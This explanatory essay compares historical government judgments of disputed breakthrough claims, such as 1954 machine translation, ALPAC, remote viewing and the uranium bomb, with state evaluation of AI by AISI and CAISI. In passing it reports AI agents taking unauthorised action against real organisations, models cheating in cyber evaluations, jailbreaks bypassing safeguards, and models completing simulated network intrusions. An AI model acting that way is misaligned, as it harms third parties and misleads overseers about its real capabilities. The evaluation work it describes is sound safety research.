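# How governments have judged disputed claims of breakthrough capability, and the lessons for state evaluation of AI

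## What a disputed capability claim is and who judges it

A disputed capability claim is a statement, contested by informed people, that someone can do something important and new. For example, an inventor announces a new energy source and physicists doubt him. An air force warns that the enemy has built a better bomber, and the army suspects that the air force wants a bigger budget. A company reports that its AI model can break into computer networks by itself, and critics call the report advertising. Governments often have to judge such claims because they buy weapons, fund research and are responsible for public safety. The evidence is often secret or indirect, and much of it comes from people who gain if the government believes them.

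Since 2023, Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up public bodies to test advanced AI models. Their staff face questions much like those that intelligence officers and physicists faced about atomic bombs, missiles and supposed miracle machines. The older disputes are easier to learn from because historians now know the right answer in most of them.

### Capability, intention and forecast

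A capability claim is about what someone can do now. Whether they will do it is a question about intentions, and whether they will be able to do it in five years is a forecast. Each requires different evidence. A good test can come close to settling what a machine can do today, but testing the machine can't show what its owner has decided, and a forecast can't be checked until the period it covers has passed.

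In practice, people mix forecasts with capability claims. On 20 September 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. This forecast rested on the capability claim that the Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb, which was already false because Soviet scientists had tested one on 29 August.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, has to separate the same questions about capability and intentions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. The finding about capability was that the best success rate on these simplified tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. At that time AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted, which for an AI system is the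 nearest thing to a finding about intentions. Evidence about intentions can change quickly. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Its staff then had to investigate why a model had behaved that way, because test scores would not have explained it.

The same researchers warned readers not to treat their report as a forecast. They had found that the length of the cyber tasks a model could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months. A forecast that extended this trend into 2026 would have been too low. In May 2026, AISI found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend.

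### Who makes the claim and who judges it

The claimant is the person or body that asserts a capability, and its position affects how much the assertion is worth. An inventor often believes sincerely in the work, knows it better than anyone, and refuses to show the details for fear of theft. A company also knows its product well, but it can overstate a capability to impress investors or understate it to calm regulators. A rival, such as a firm warning about a competitor or a military service seeking money to counter an enemy weapon, makes claims about someone else's capability and usually knows less than it implies. A foreign state may boast to deter or keep silent to surprise, so its public statements are weak evidence of whether it has a capability.

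The assessor is whoever judges the claim for the government. An intelligence agency can see what others hide, through intercepted messages, satellite pictures and agents' reports. It tends to miss technical reasons why something can or cannot work, and anything that leaves no trace it knows how to collect. A scientific panel can tell whether the claim fits established theory and published results, but tends to miss practical advances that its members have not met in their own work. A state laboratory can test the thing itself, but tends to miss whatever the sample does not show, including what a more patient or more skilful user could get out of it. Better staff can only partly correct these weaknesses, which come mostly from what each assessor is able to examine.

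All of these assessors now work on AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence for the United States, has begun to judge AI models. The nearest thing to a scientific panel is the group behind the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and AISI coordinated. AISI and its American counterpart work mainly as state laboratories.

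### False alarms, misses and the weight of evidence

An assessor can raise a false alarm, by accepting a capability that does not exist, or miss one that does, by rejecting or neglecting it. American intelligence agencies raised a false alarm in October 2002 when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The Soviet bomb in September 1949 was a miss. Officials also make this error when they wrongly turn away an inventor, though newspapers rarely report such cases.

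With the evidence fixed, an assessor can reduce one error only at the price of the other. If officials demand more proof before they believe, they will raise fewer false alarms and miss more real capabilities. Better evidence is the only way to cut both, and Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a measure of how good a piece of evidence is. In its odds form the rule is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

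The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the capability exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the capability does not exist.

Suppose a company claims that its model can take over a well-defended office network without human help. Before any test, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is true. The assessor then tests the model once on a simulated network. A model with the skill would succeed 60% of the time, and a model without it would succeed 5% of the time, through luck or some shortcut in the simulation. (The figures are invented, but shortcuts are a real problem. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.) The model succeeds. The likelihood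 ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12, so the odds that the claim is true rise from 1:4 to 12:4, or 3:1. The assessor should now put the probability at 75%.

A more sceptical colleague who began at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, would end at 12 to 99, a probability of about 11%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same test, but they still disagree about whether the claim is true. Much of the disagreement in capability disputes comes from different starting odds in this way, so more argument about the test result will not resolve it.

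A striking demonstration may also be weak evidence under this rule. If a fraud could stage it as easily as an honest inventor, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. An assessor therefore has to estimate how often the evidence would appear if the claim were false. This is hard because the claimant usually knows far more than the assessor about how to produce the effect without the capability.

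### The state bodies that test AI

The British government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems, with tests of cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomous work and the strength of safety measures. It depends for much of its access on developers, who let it query their models, in some cases before release. It also has to choose which models to test. According to *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, an early statement of its method, the institute could not test every released model and picked those it thought most likely to have harmful capabilities.

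On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. The government said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that its work would not change. In the same release the government announced an agreement on the use of AI in public services with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests. The British state therefore assesses these companies' claims and is also a prospective customer.

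The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. In June 2025, NIST announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST 2025). By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a change that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as recent.

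"Super intelligence" in the testing centre's latest name means AI in general, not machines that surpass human beings. It is President Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *AISN #83* when six companies signed a White House accord under that title on 29 September. An executive order of the same day, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", has spread the term through the government. To comply, NASA is changing the wording of public pages such as Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). Most of the testing centre's published work still carries the name CAISI.

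NIST sets out the centre's duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' systems, which is close to the work of an intelligence agency. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and joined AISI in testing the cyber skills of another model, Kimi K3. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models.

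The centre's first benchmark with the company Scale AI, DualChem, consists of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject and Scale built the test. Scale then tried it on about 30 models, and FedScoop reported accuracy of around 50% in general and 67% for the best. The questions are private because models tend to do well on widely circulated tests through having seen the material in training. A high score on a public test may therefore have a likelihood ratio not far above 1. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.

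The NSA became the newest of these judges in June 2026, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to help decide which models have cyber skills advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Bennet (2026) reported in *Tim Kosiba* that the agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to all the models on the market and was in talks with developers. He would not confirm whether any company had yet let the NSA into an unreleased model. The NSA also wants these models for its own operations, so it too is both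 judge and customer.

### Terms used in AI testing

Elicitation means drawing out the best a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing power and repeated attempts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. An assessor who tries a model casually will therefore tend to miss capabilities it has. AISI acknowledges that its own tests may understate the most a model can do, partly because it does not always build special tools for each model or give it as much computing time as it could use.

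Safeguards are the training and filters that companies add to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and a jailbreak is a way around them. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a jailbreak for every system it had tested, each of which worked across many kinds of harmful request. Finding one took about ten minutes of expert time for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Once jailbroken, the models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

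A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In one of AISI's ranges, a model has to find nine "flags", short pieces of text that mark the stages of an intrusion. In results AISI published in 2025, models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three flags but seldom the other two. By spring 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, the second being OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

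An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run and test it. (An open-source model also comes with its code and training process.) An assessor can examine such a model without permission, but users can cheaply remove its safeguards. These models are also close behind the best closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

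### The limits of historical cases

Historians and official inquiries write mostly about disasters. A panel that correctly rejects a deluded inventor's claim within a week leaves few records and no memoirs. A capability that officials overlooked and nobody ever used may never come to light. The share of failures among famous cases therefore does not show how often assessors fail.

This selection also distorts the lessons people draw. Suppose the assessor relied on a single source in eight out of ten famous failures. This doesn't show that single sources cause failure, because successful assessments may have relied on them just as often. If eight out of ten successes did, the likelihood ratio is 1, and reliance on a single source doesn't help predict which judgments will go wrong. Calculating the ratio requires data on successes, the cases about which the least has become public.

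Governments hold back any document that would expose a living source or a method still in use, so the released documents may not include the ones that persuaded an assessor. Selective release can also make agencies look worse, because a parliamentary inquiry can force out the records of a failure while those of comparable successes stay secret. The public record of AI testing already has similar gaps. AISI has published evaluations of named models, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name models or companies and omits details of the most sensitive tests, to prevent misuse.

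Hindsight is harder to correct for. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave readers a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving each group a different ending. Those readers judged the ending they had heard to be more likely than did readers who were given the same account without an ending. Someone who knows that the Soviet bomb existed will likewise pick out the reports that pointed to it and wonder how the CIA could have overlooked them. A fair judgment of an assessor has to be based on the evidence the assessor had at the time, including the reports that pointed the other way.

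AI models also differ from most of the things governments had to judge in the past. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model, whereas a government could not repeatedly launch a rival's missile to test it. But a missile stayed much the same for years, while a company can update its model after the test, and new tools can make an unchanged model more capable. An assessor's verdict on a model can therefore be correct when it is made and out of date a few months later.

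## What exactly is claimed: an effect, a demonstration or a usable capability

Even an up-to-date verdict is no help if it addresses a different claim from the one in dispute. People who announce a new capability may be making any of four claims. The first is that an effect exists, meaning that something happens more often than chance and known causes would explain. The second is that a demonstration worked, meaning that somebody produced the promised result under conditions they chose. The third, a larger claim, is that the capability is usable in ordinary conditions by people who did not build it. The fourth and largest is that it changes outcomes, for instance by saving money or winning a battle.

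A program that translates Russian into English has an effect if it picks the right English word more often than guesswork would. A demonstration succeeds if the program turns some chosen sentences into good English in front of an audience. The program is usable if a chemist can give it any article in her field and rely on the result. It changes outcomes if chemists then learn of Soviet research sooner, or more cheaply, than they did with human translators.

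Evidence for one of these claims may barely support another. If engineers can prepare a good demonstration without solving the general problem, the demonstration is weak evidence that the program is usable. Doubts about each step also compound. Suppose an assessor sees an 80% chance that a demonstration was genuine, a 50% chance that the machine works in ordinary conditions if it was, and a 50% chance that the machine changes any outcome if it works in those conditions. The chance that it changes an outcome is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. An enthusiast who defends the demonstration and a sceptic who calls the machine useless can both be right, and they can argue for years without noticing that their claims are compatible.

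### The translation demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. One translation read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." IBM had built the system with Leon Dostert of Georgetown University. *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by the historian John Hutchins, reports that the story was on the front pages of the major American newspapers the next day.

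The computer held 250 Russian words and word endings and applied six rules for reordering words, choosing between two meanings, and adding or dropping words. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported that the six rules covered every word in the roughly sixty sentences of the demonstration, and that Dostert thought scientific writing in general might need a hundred rules. Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry. According to Asia Times, Dostert had picked sentences with a simple structure and little ambiguity. The same small team therefore chose the sentences, the vocabulary and the rules, and could fit each to the others.

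Nobody hid this. Newspapers printed the 250-word figure, and Dostert said that one could not yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. But he also forecast that in five years, perhaps three, computers might be translating several languages in important fields. He assumed that turning the demonstration into a usable capability would mostly mean adding words and rules.

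The assumption was wrong because ambiguity grows much faster than vocabulary. Nearly every word in a small dictionary made for a few chemistry sentences needs only one translation, but many words in a general dictionary need several. If each word in a twenty-word sentence has two possible translations, the program has to choose among more than a million combinations (2²⁰). Alt (1960) wrote in a survey of the field that nobody could yet feed a foreign text into a computer and get back an acceptable translation. He still thought it plausible that fully automatic translation of fair quality would arrive within a few years.

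### ALPAC's comparison with human translators

The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation research for about a decade when they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1964 the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, gave two acceptable reasons for funding such work. Either it was challenging research relevant to an agency's mission, or it promised early savings or met an operational need. The committee decided that most of the money had been spent for the second, practical reason, and it judged the work on that basis.

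*Language and Machines*, the 1966 ALPAC report, defined machine translation as turning text into useful text in another language with no human translator or editor. By that definition, it found no machine translation of general scientific writing and expected none soon. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more.

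The committee printed four systems' recent translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One gave "onion/bow" because the Russian word means both. Another translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and a third translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". The sentences from 1954 read better than any of these translations, and ALPAC called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

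The committee used a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit research organisation, to measure quality. Its researchers gave readers the same Russian documents in a human translation, in raw output from the US Air Force's machine translation system, and in output that an editor had corrected. The table shows how readers of the machine versions did compared with readers of the human translation.

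| Version read | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers with no alternative might have accepted these losses, but these readers had one that was faster and cheaper. The Air Force's centre took 109 days on average to deliver a document, while the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Machine-aided translation at the Air Force cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside contractors and $16 per 1,000 English words for the Joint Publications Research Service. (English translations from Russian tend to be longer than the originals,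 so the true gap between the Air Force and the Service was somewhat smaller.) Experts also judged the Service's translations to be better.

ALPAC then asked whether even a good machine would change much. The Joint Publications Research Service used about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. The committee found no intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translation, and it heard that analysts had no time to read more than they already received. The government was spending about $13 million a year on translation, so there was little to save, and it had spent about $20 million in ten years on machine translation and related research.

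The committee was not against computers, and it described a more modest use of them that was already a usable capability. In an experiment by the West German armed forces, a computer printed a list of each document's technical terms and their translations. Translators without the list took 66% longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors.

Critics later objected that ALPAC had judged research by its immediate use. Hutchins (1996) pointed out that the report dismissed "nonexistent machine translation" before discussing the machines at all. The objection is only partly fair. The committee wanted the research to continue "in the name of science", and Pierce proposed $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. He did so because colleagues feared that officials would take the report as a reason to stop paying for the whole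 field. They had grounds for the fear, since many projects did end and Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the committee had dismissed machine translation as "of little present or future value". The committee had actually said that it foresaw no practical improvement, and it had quoted a leading researcher who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

ALPAC was right about the machines of the mid-1960s, but its judgment of the need for machine translation was weaker, because it looked mainly at the American government's demand for translations into English. In 1970 the Air Force installed a new system, Systran, for readers who wanted a rough version quickly. From 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated public weather forecasts from English into French. The 1954 demonstration had been misleading because it handled only a narrow range of language, but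 a narrow range was enough for Météo, since forecasts use few words and repeat the same sentence patterns.

### The Lighthill report and its critics

Britain had a similar argument a few years later about AI as a whole. The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, to survey the field, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill divided the research into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and general-purpose robots, which were supposed to connect the other two. He saw some value in automation and brain research where the researchers stayed close to a real problem. He thought robot building had failed, and that no part of the field had made the impact its leaders promised. His main technical reason was what he called the combinatorial explosion, which had also defeated the translators. A program that can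 solve a toy problem has too many possibilities to search when the problem grows.

The council printed several replies along with the report. Donald Michie defended the robot research at Edinburgh, where his colleagues were building Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Lighthill could accept that Freddy worked, since he doubted only that such successes would extend to ordinary surroundings. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that the work Lighthill wanted to cut was basic research with its own aims. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied similarly in a review the following year that Lighthill had overlooked the people who were studying intelligence for its own sake, independently of industrial uses and the study of the brain.

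In his review, McCarthy also complained that too many AI researchers made a computer do something no computer had done before and published a paper to announce it, without studying the mechanism that made it possible. He and Lighthill largely agreed on this. They disagreed about whether a field with many demonstrations and few products deserved public money, and no experiment could have settled that. Lighthill made no measurements like ALPAC's comparison of readers, so his critics had less to check. The British government did not fund AI on a large scale again until the Alvey programme of 1983.

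### Shared tests with held-out data

Pierce had also criticised speech recognition, comparing its researchers to mad inventors in a letter published in 1969. When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a new speech programme in the mid-1980s, it needed a defence against this kind of criticism. Its programme manager, Charles Wayne, used a shared test, which the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988) ran as a neutral referee.

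The bureau gave every team the same recordings for developing its system and held back others. Later each team ran its system on the held-back recordings, and the bureau scored all the results in the same way. The usual score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

A system that makes 6 such errors in 100 spoken words has a rate of 6%. In an early test, the systems had to recognise questions about naval ships, drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

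A team could no longer fit its rules to the sentences the audience would judge it on, as Dostert's had done. Funders could also see whether this year's system was better than last year's. The method shifted the argument from whether a demonstration was impressive to how many errors a system made on unseen material.

A held-out test still measures performance only on the kind of material it contains. Speakers had read the naval questions aloud from a script, so a low error rate was poor evidence about hesitant speech in a noisy room. DARPA and NIST dealt with this by introducing harder material over the years, including news broadcasts and telephone conversations. They used similar tests for translation. Google's system ranked first in NIST's translation tests in 2005, and in 2006 the company opened a public translation service based on the same statistical approach. Half a century after the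 New York demonstration, anyone with an internet connection could try machine translation on their own text.

### Remote viewing

For about two decades, American military and intelligence agencies paid for research on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant place or hidden object without any ordinary source of information. In 1995 the CIA commissioned a review from the American Institutes for Research (AIR). AIR asked two outsiders with opposing views to examine the laboratory evidence: Jessica Utts, a statistician, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist and long-standing critic of parapsychology. The review team separately examined how the agencies had used remote viewing in practice.

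In a typical experiment, a viewer described a picture he could not see. A judge then ranked five pictures, including the real target, by how well they matched the description. Chance alone would put the real target first one time in five. Utts found that the scores were well above chance and that different laboratories had reported effects of similar size. She concluded that psychic functioning was well established by the standards of any other science.

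Hyman accepted that luck probably could not explain the results, and he did not think that researchers had produced them by hiding their failures. But he would not call them psychic, because the judge in the most recent experiments was the project's own chief investigator and independent laboratories had not yet repeated the work. A subtle flaw in the method would produce scores above chance, just as telepathy would. The statistics could therefore be strong evidence against luck but almost no evidence for telepathy over a flaw (a likelihood ratio near 1). Utts and Hyman agreed about the numbers but not about their cause, so even the claim that an effect exists can contain two claims, one that the results are not luck and another about what produced them.

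The review of practical use was clearer, as the reviewers found no case in which a remote viewer's report had guided an intelligence operation. The reports were vague, contained much that was wrong or irrelevant, and needed a lot of interpretation. The reviewers also suspected that in some celebrated successes the viewers had known more about the target than people realised. The programme closed that year.

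Its managers could reach that decision without settling whether Utts or Hyman was right. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that remote viewing is real and a viewer picks the right site out of five a third of the time, rather than the fifth expected by chance. An analyst who followed the viewer would still search the wrong site two times out of three. The failure in the field did not refute Utts, because a real effect may be too weak to use.

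### What AISI found out about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* summarises the company's own tests, which found that the model could, when told to, discover and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities in major operating systems, meaning flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic also suggested that the model was too dangerous for public release. The company was making a claim about what the model could do to real software and hinting at a larger one about the damage that would follow.

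The sceptics disputed the scale of the claim. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* cited an analysis by the technology site Tom's Hardware, which found that Anthropic had extrapolated its figure of thousands of severe flaws from fewer than 200 reports checked by hand. The site's reporters called the model's "super-hacker" image little more than a sales pitch. Two hundred reports drawn at random would give a good estimate of how many of the thousands were genuine, so the objection has force only if the sample was not random or the checkers were too lenient. Even a model that had found only 200 serious flaws would be important, so the sceptics cast doubt on the number of flaws more than on the model's ability to find them.

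AISI tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden flag. No model could complete any puzzle at that level before April 2025. However, each puzzle tests a separate skill, while a real attack requires an intruder to string dozens of steps together.

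AISI therefore also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from a first look around a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. But one success with no human help is enough to show that the model could complete the range.

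The range had no defenders and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already had access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. AISI had confirmed a substantial capability and left the larger claim open, although some readers took this as a rebuff to Anthropic.

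Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment. Quinn took this as a sign that the model lacked some skills needed in complex networks. AISI was more careful, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the industrial part. A later version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

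### The harder range

In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find, which left the results open to an obvious objection. To answer it, AISI spent five months on a new range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, explains that this range had stronger security controls and no planted route.

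The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. A model starts on a machine with hacking tools but no login details, and has to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected the range to last much longer. The five hours in that headline were the model's fastest run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

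The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do in its ranges. This behaviour is better evidence of general skill than a high score would be, because no one could have tuned the models for a route that AISI itself did not know about.

The network was still easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. The models' task was to obtain a login credential, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. An error in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network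 and attacks that start inside it, as Thesis9 noted in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Other differences made the network harder to attack. It was small and had no cloud services or real users to trick, so an attacker had fewer ways in.

AISI also ran the models without their cyber safeguards, as it repeated in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The result therefore concerns what the models can do, and a member of the public who asks the released version for the same help may get a refusal.

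Twelve successes in twelve runs put the model's true success rate on this network at 74% or more, by the same 95% standard. More runs on this network would narrow that range, but AISI would still have a sample of one network from which to judge how the model would do on other companies' networks. Similarly, running Dostert's computer a thousand times on its sixty sentences would not have shown how well it could translate the next chemistry journal.

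OpenAI's claim was precise enough to check. The company rates a model's cyber skills as "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the rating, and those results closely fit the second condition. The remaining doubt is whether a network with a credential protection switched off and a faulty router counts as hardened.

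There is less evidence that the condition about many real systems is met. The testing company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite".

Testers disagree about how closely these tests match ordinary conditions. In July 2026 David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the industry was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords,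 so a real network may well be easier to enter than Zero Energy.

The evidence on outcomes has already changed once. In late September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It judged these attacks faster and cheaper than earlier ones but not novel, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A week later, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's Peter Haigh wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation. The attacks reported in November did not need the kind of original research that the Astra models did in Zero Energy, so they are poor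 evidence of whether the ability to do such research has yet had any effect outside the laboratory.

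## How much weight to give expert judgments of what is possible

When a claim is new, there is often nothing to test yet, so officials ask experts whether the claimed capability is possible. The answer "this cannot work" is quick and easy to give. By Bayes' rule, its value depends on how often experts say the same about things that turn out to work, which in turn depends on their reasons. An expert may mean that the claim violates the conservation of energy or contradicts a measured physical rate, or only that nobody in his own country builds such things.

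| | Government accepted or funded it | Experts rejected or resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| **Real capability** | Uranium bomb, Britain, 1940–41: a calculation showed that a small mass of one kind of uranium would explode | V-2 rocket, Britain, 1943: sceptics assumed solid fuel, which made the rocket seem too big to build or hide |
| **Capability nobody has reliably shown** | Hafnium weapon, United States, 1999–2004: officials trusted one group's X-ray experiments despite a millionfold conflict with theory | Cold fusion, United States, 1989 and 2004: the reported heat came without the particles that fusion produces |

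### The uranium bomb

In early 1940 physicists had good reasons to think a uranium bomb impossible. A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. But over 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many of the neutrons. Adding water slows the neutrons and makes them better at splitting nuclei, but each step of the chain reaction then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the uranium would burst its container and stop reacting after releasing about as much energy as an ordinary explosive.

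Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, accepted all of this. But they pointed out in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) that nobody seemed to have seriously considered a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Peierls already had a formula for the critical mass, the amount at which a sphere produces neutrons as fast as they escape through its surface. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he had published it in 1939 without putting in any numbers, and Frisch then asked him what would happen with a large sample of pure uranium-235.

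They assumed that almost every collision with a fast neutron would split a uranium-235 nucleus. Nobody had measured this, but it followed from simple theory. They put the cross-section, the target area that each nucleus presents to a neutron, at 10⁻²³ square centimetres. The density of the metal then gave the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus:

distance = 1 ÷ (nuclei per cubic centimetre × cross-section) = 2.6 cm

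Frisch and Peierls calculated a critical radius of 2.1 cm, based on 2.3 new neutrons from each fission. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams. Fast neutrons would multiply within a few billionths of a second, so much of the energy would be released before the metal flew apart. They estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite.

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of 600 grams for the critical mass was far too low. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, mainly because the real cross-section is much smaller than the one they used. In their formula the mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so halving the cross-section makes the critical mass eight times larger. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a study of the physics, still judges the analysis fundamentally sound. Their conclusion could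 hold despite such a large error because it required only that a factory could make the material and an aircraft could carry it.

The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to study the idea. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief". They could not test the main principle on a small scale, because less than the critical mass does not explode, so they checked the parts of the scheme separately. After experiments on separating the two kinds of uranium, they chose a different method from the one in the memorandum, passing a uranium gas through very fine gauze. They based their estimate of the plant's cost, about £5 million, only on kinds of gauze that already existed. Imperial Chemical Industries estimated when the material for a first bomb could be ready, and an expert at Woolwich estimated how long it would take to develop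 a gun to fire the two halves together.

The MAUD Committee estimated that a bomb would need 25 pounds (11 kg) of uranium-235, about eleven times what Frisch and Peierls had suggested. Its members admitted that the critical size was still uncertain, but thought it very unlikely that any error was large enough to change their conclusions. They were right that a bomb could be built, but too optimistic in expecting the material for the first bomb by the end of 1943.

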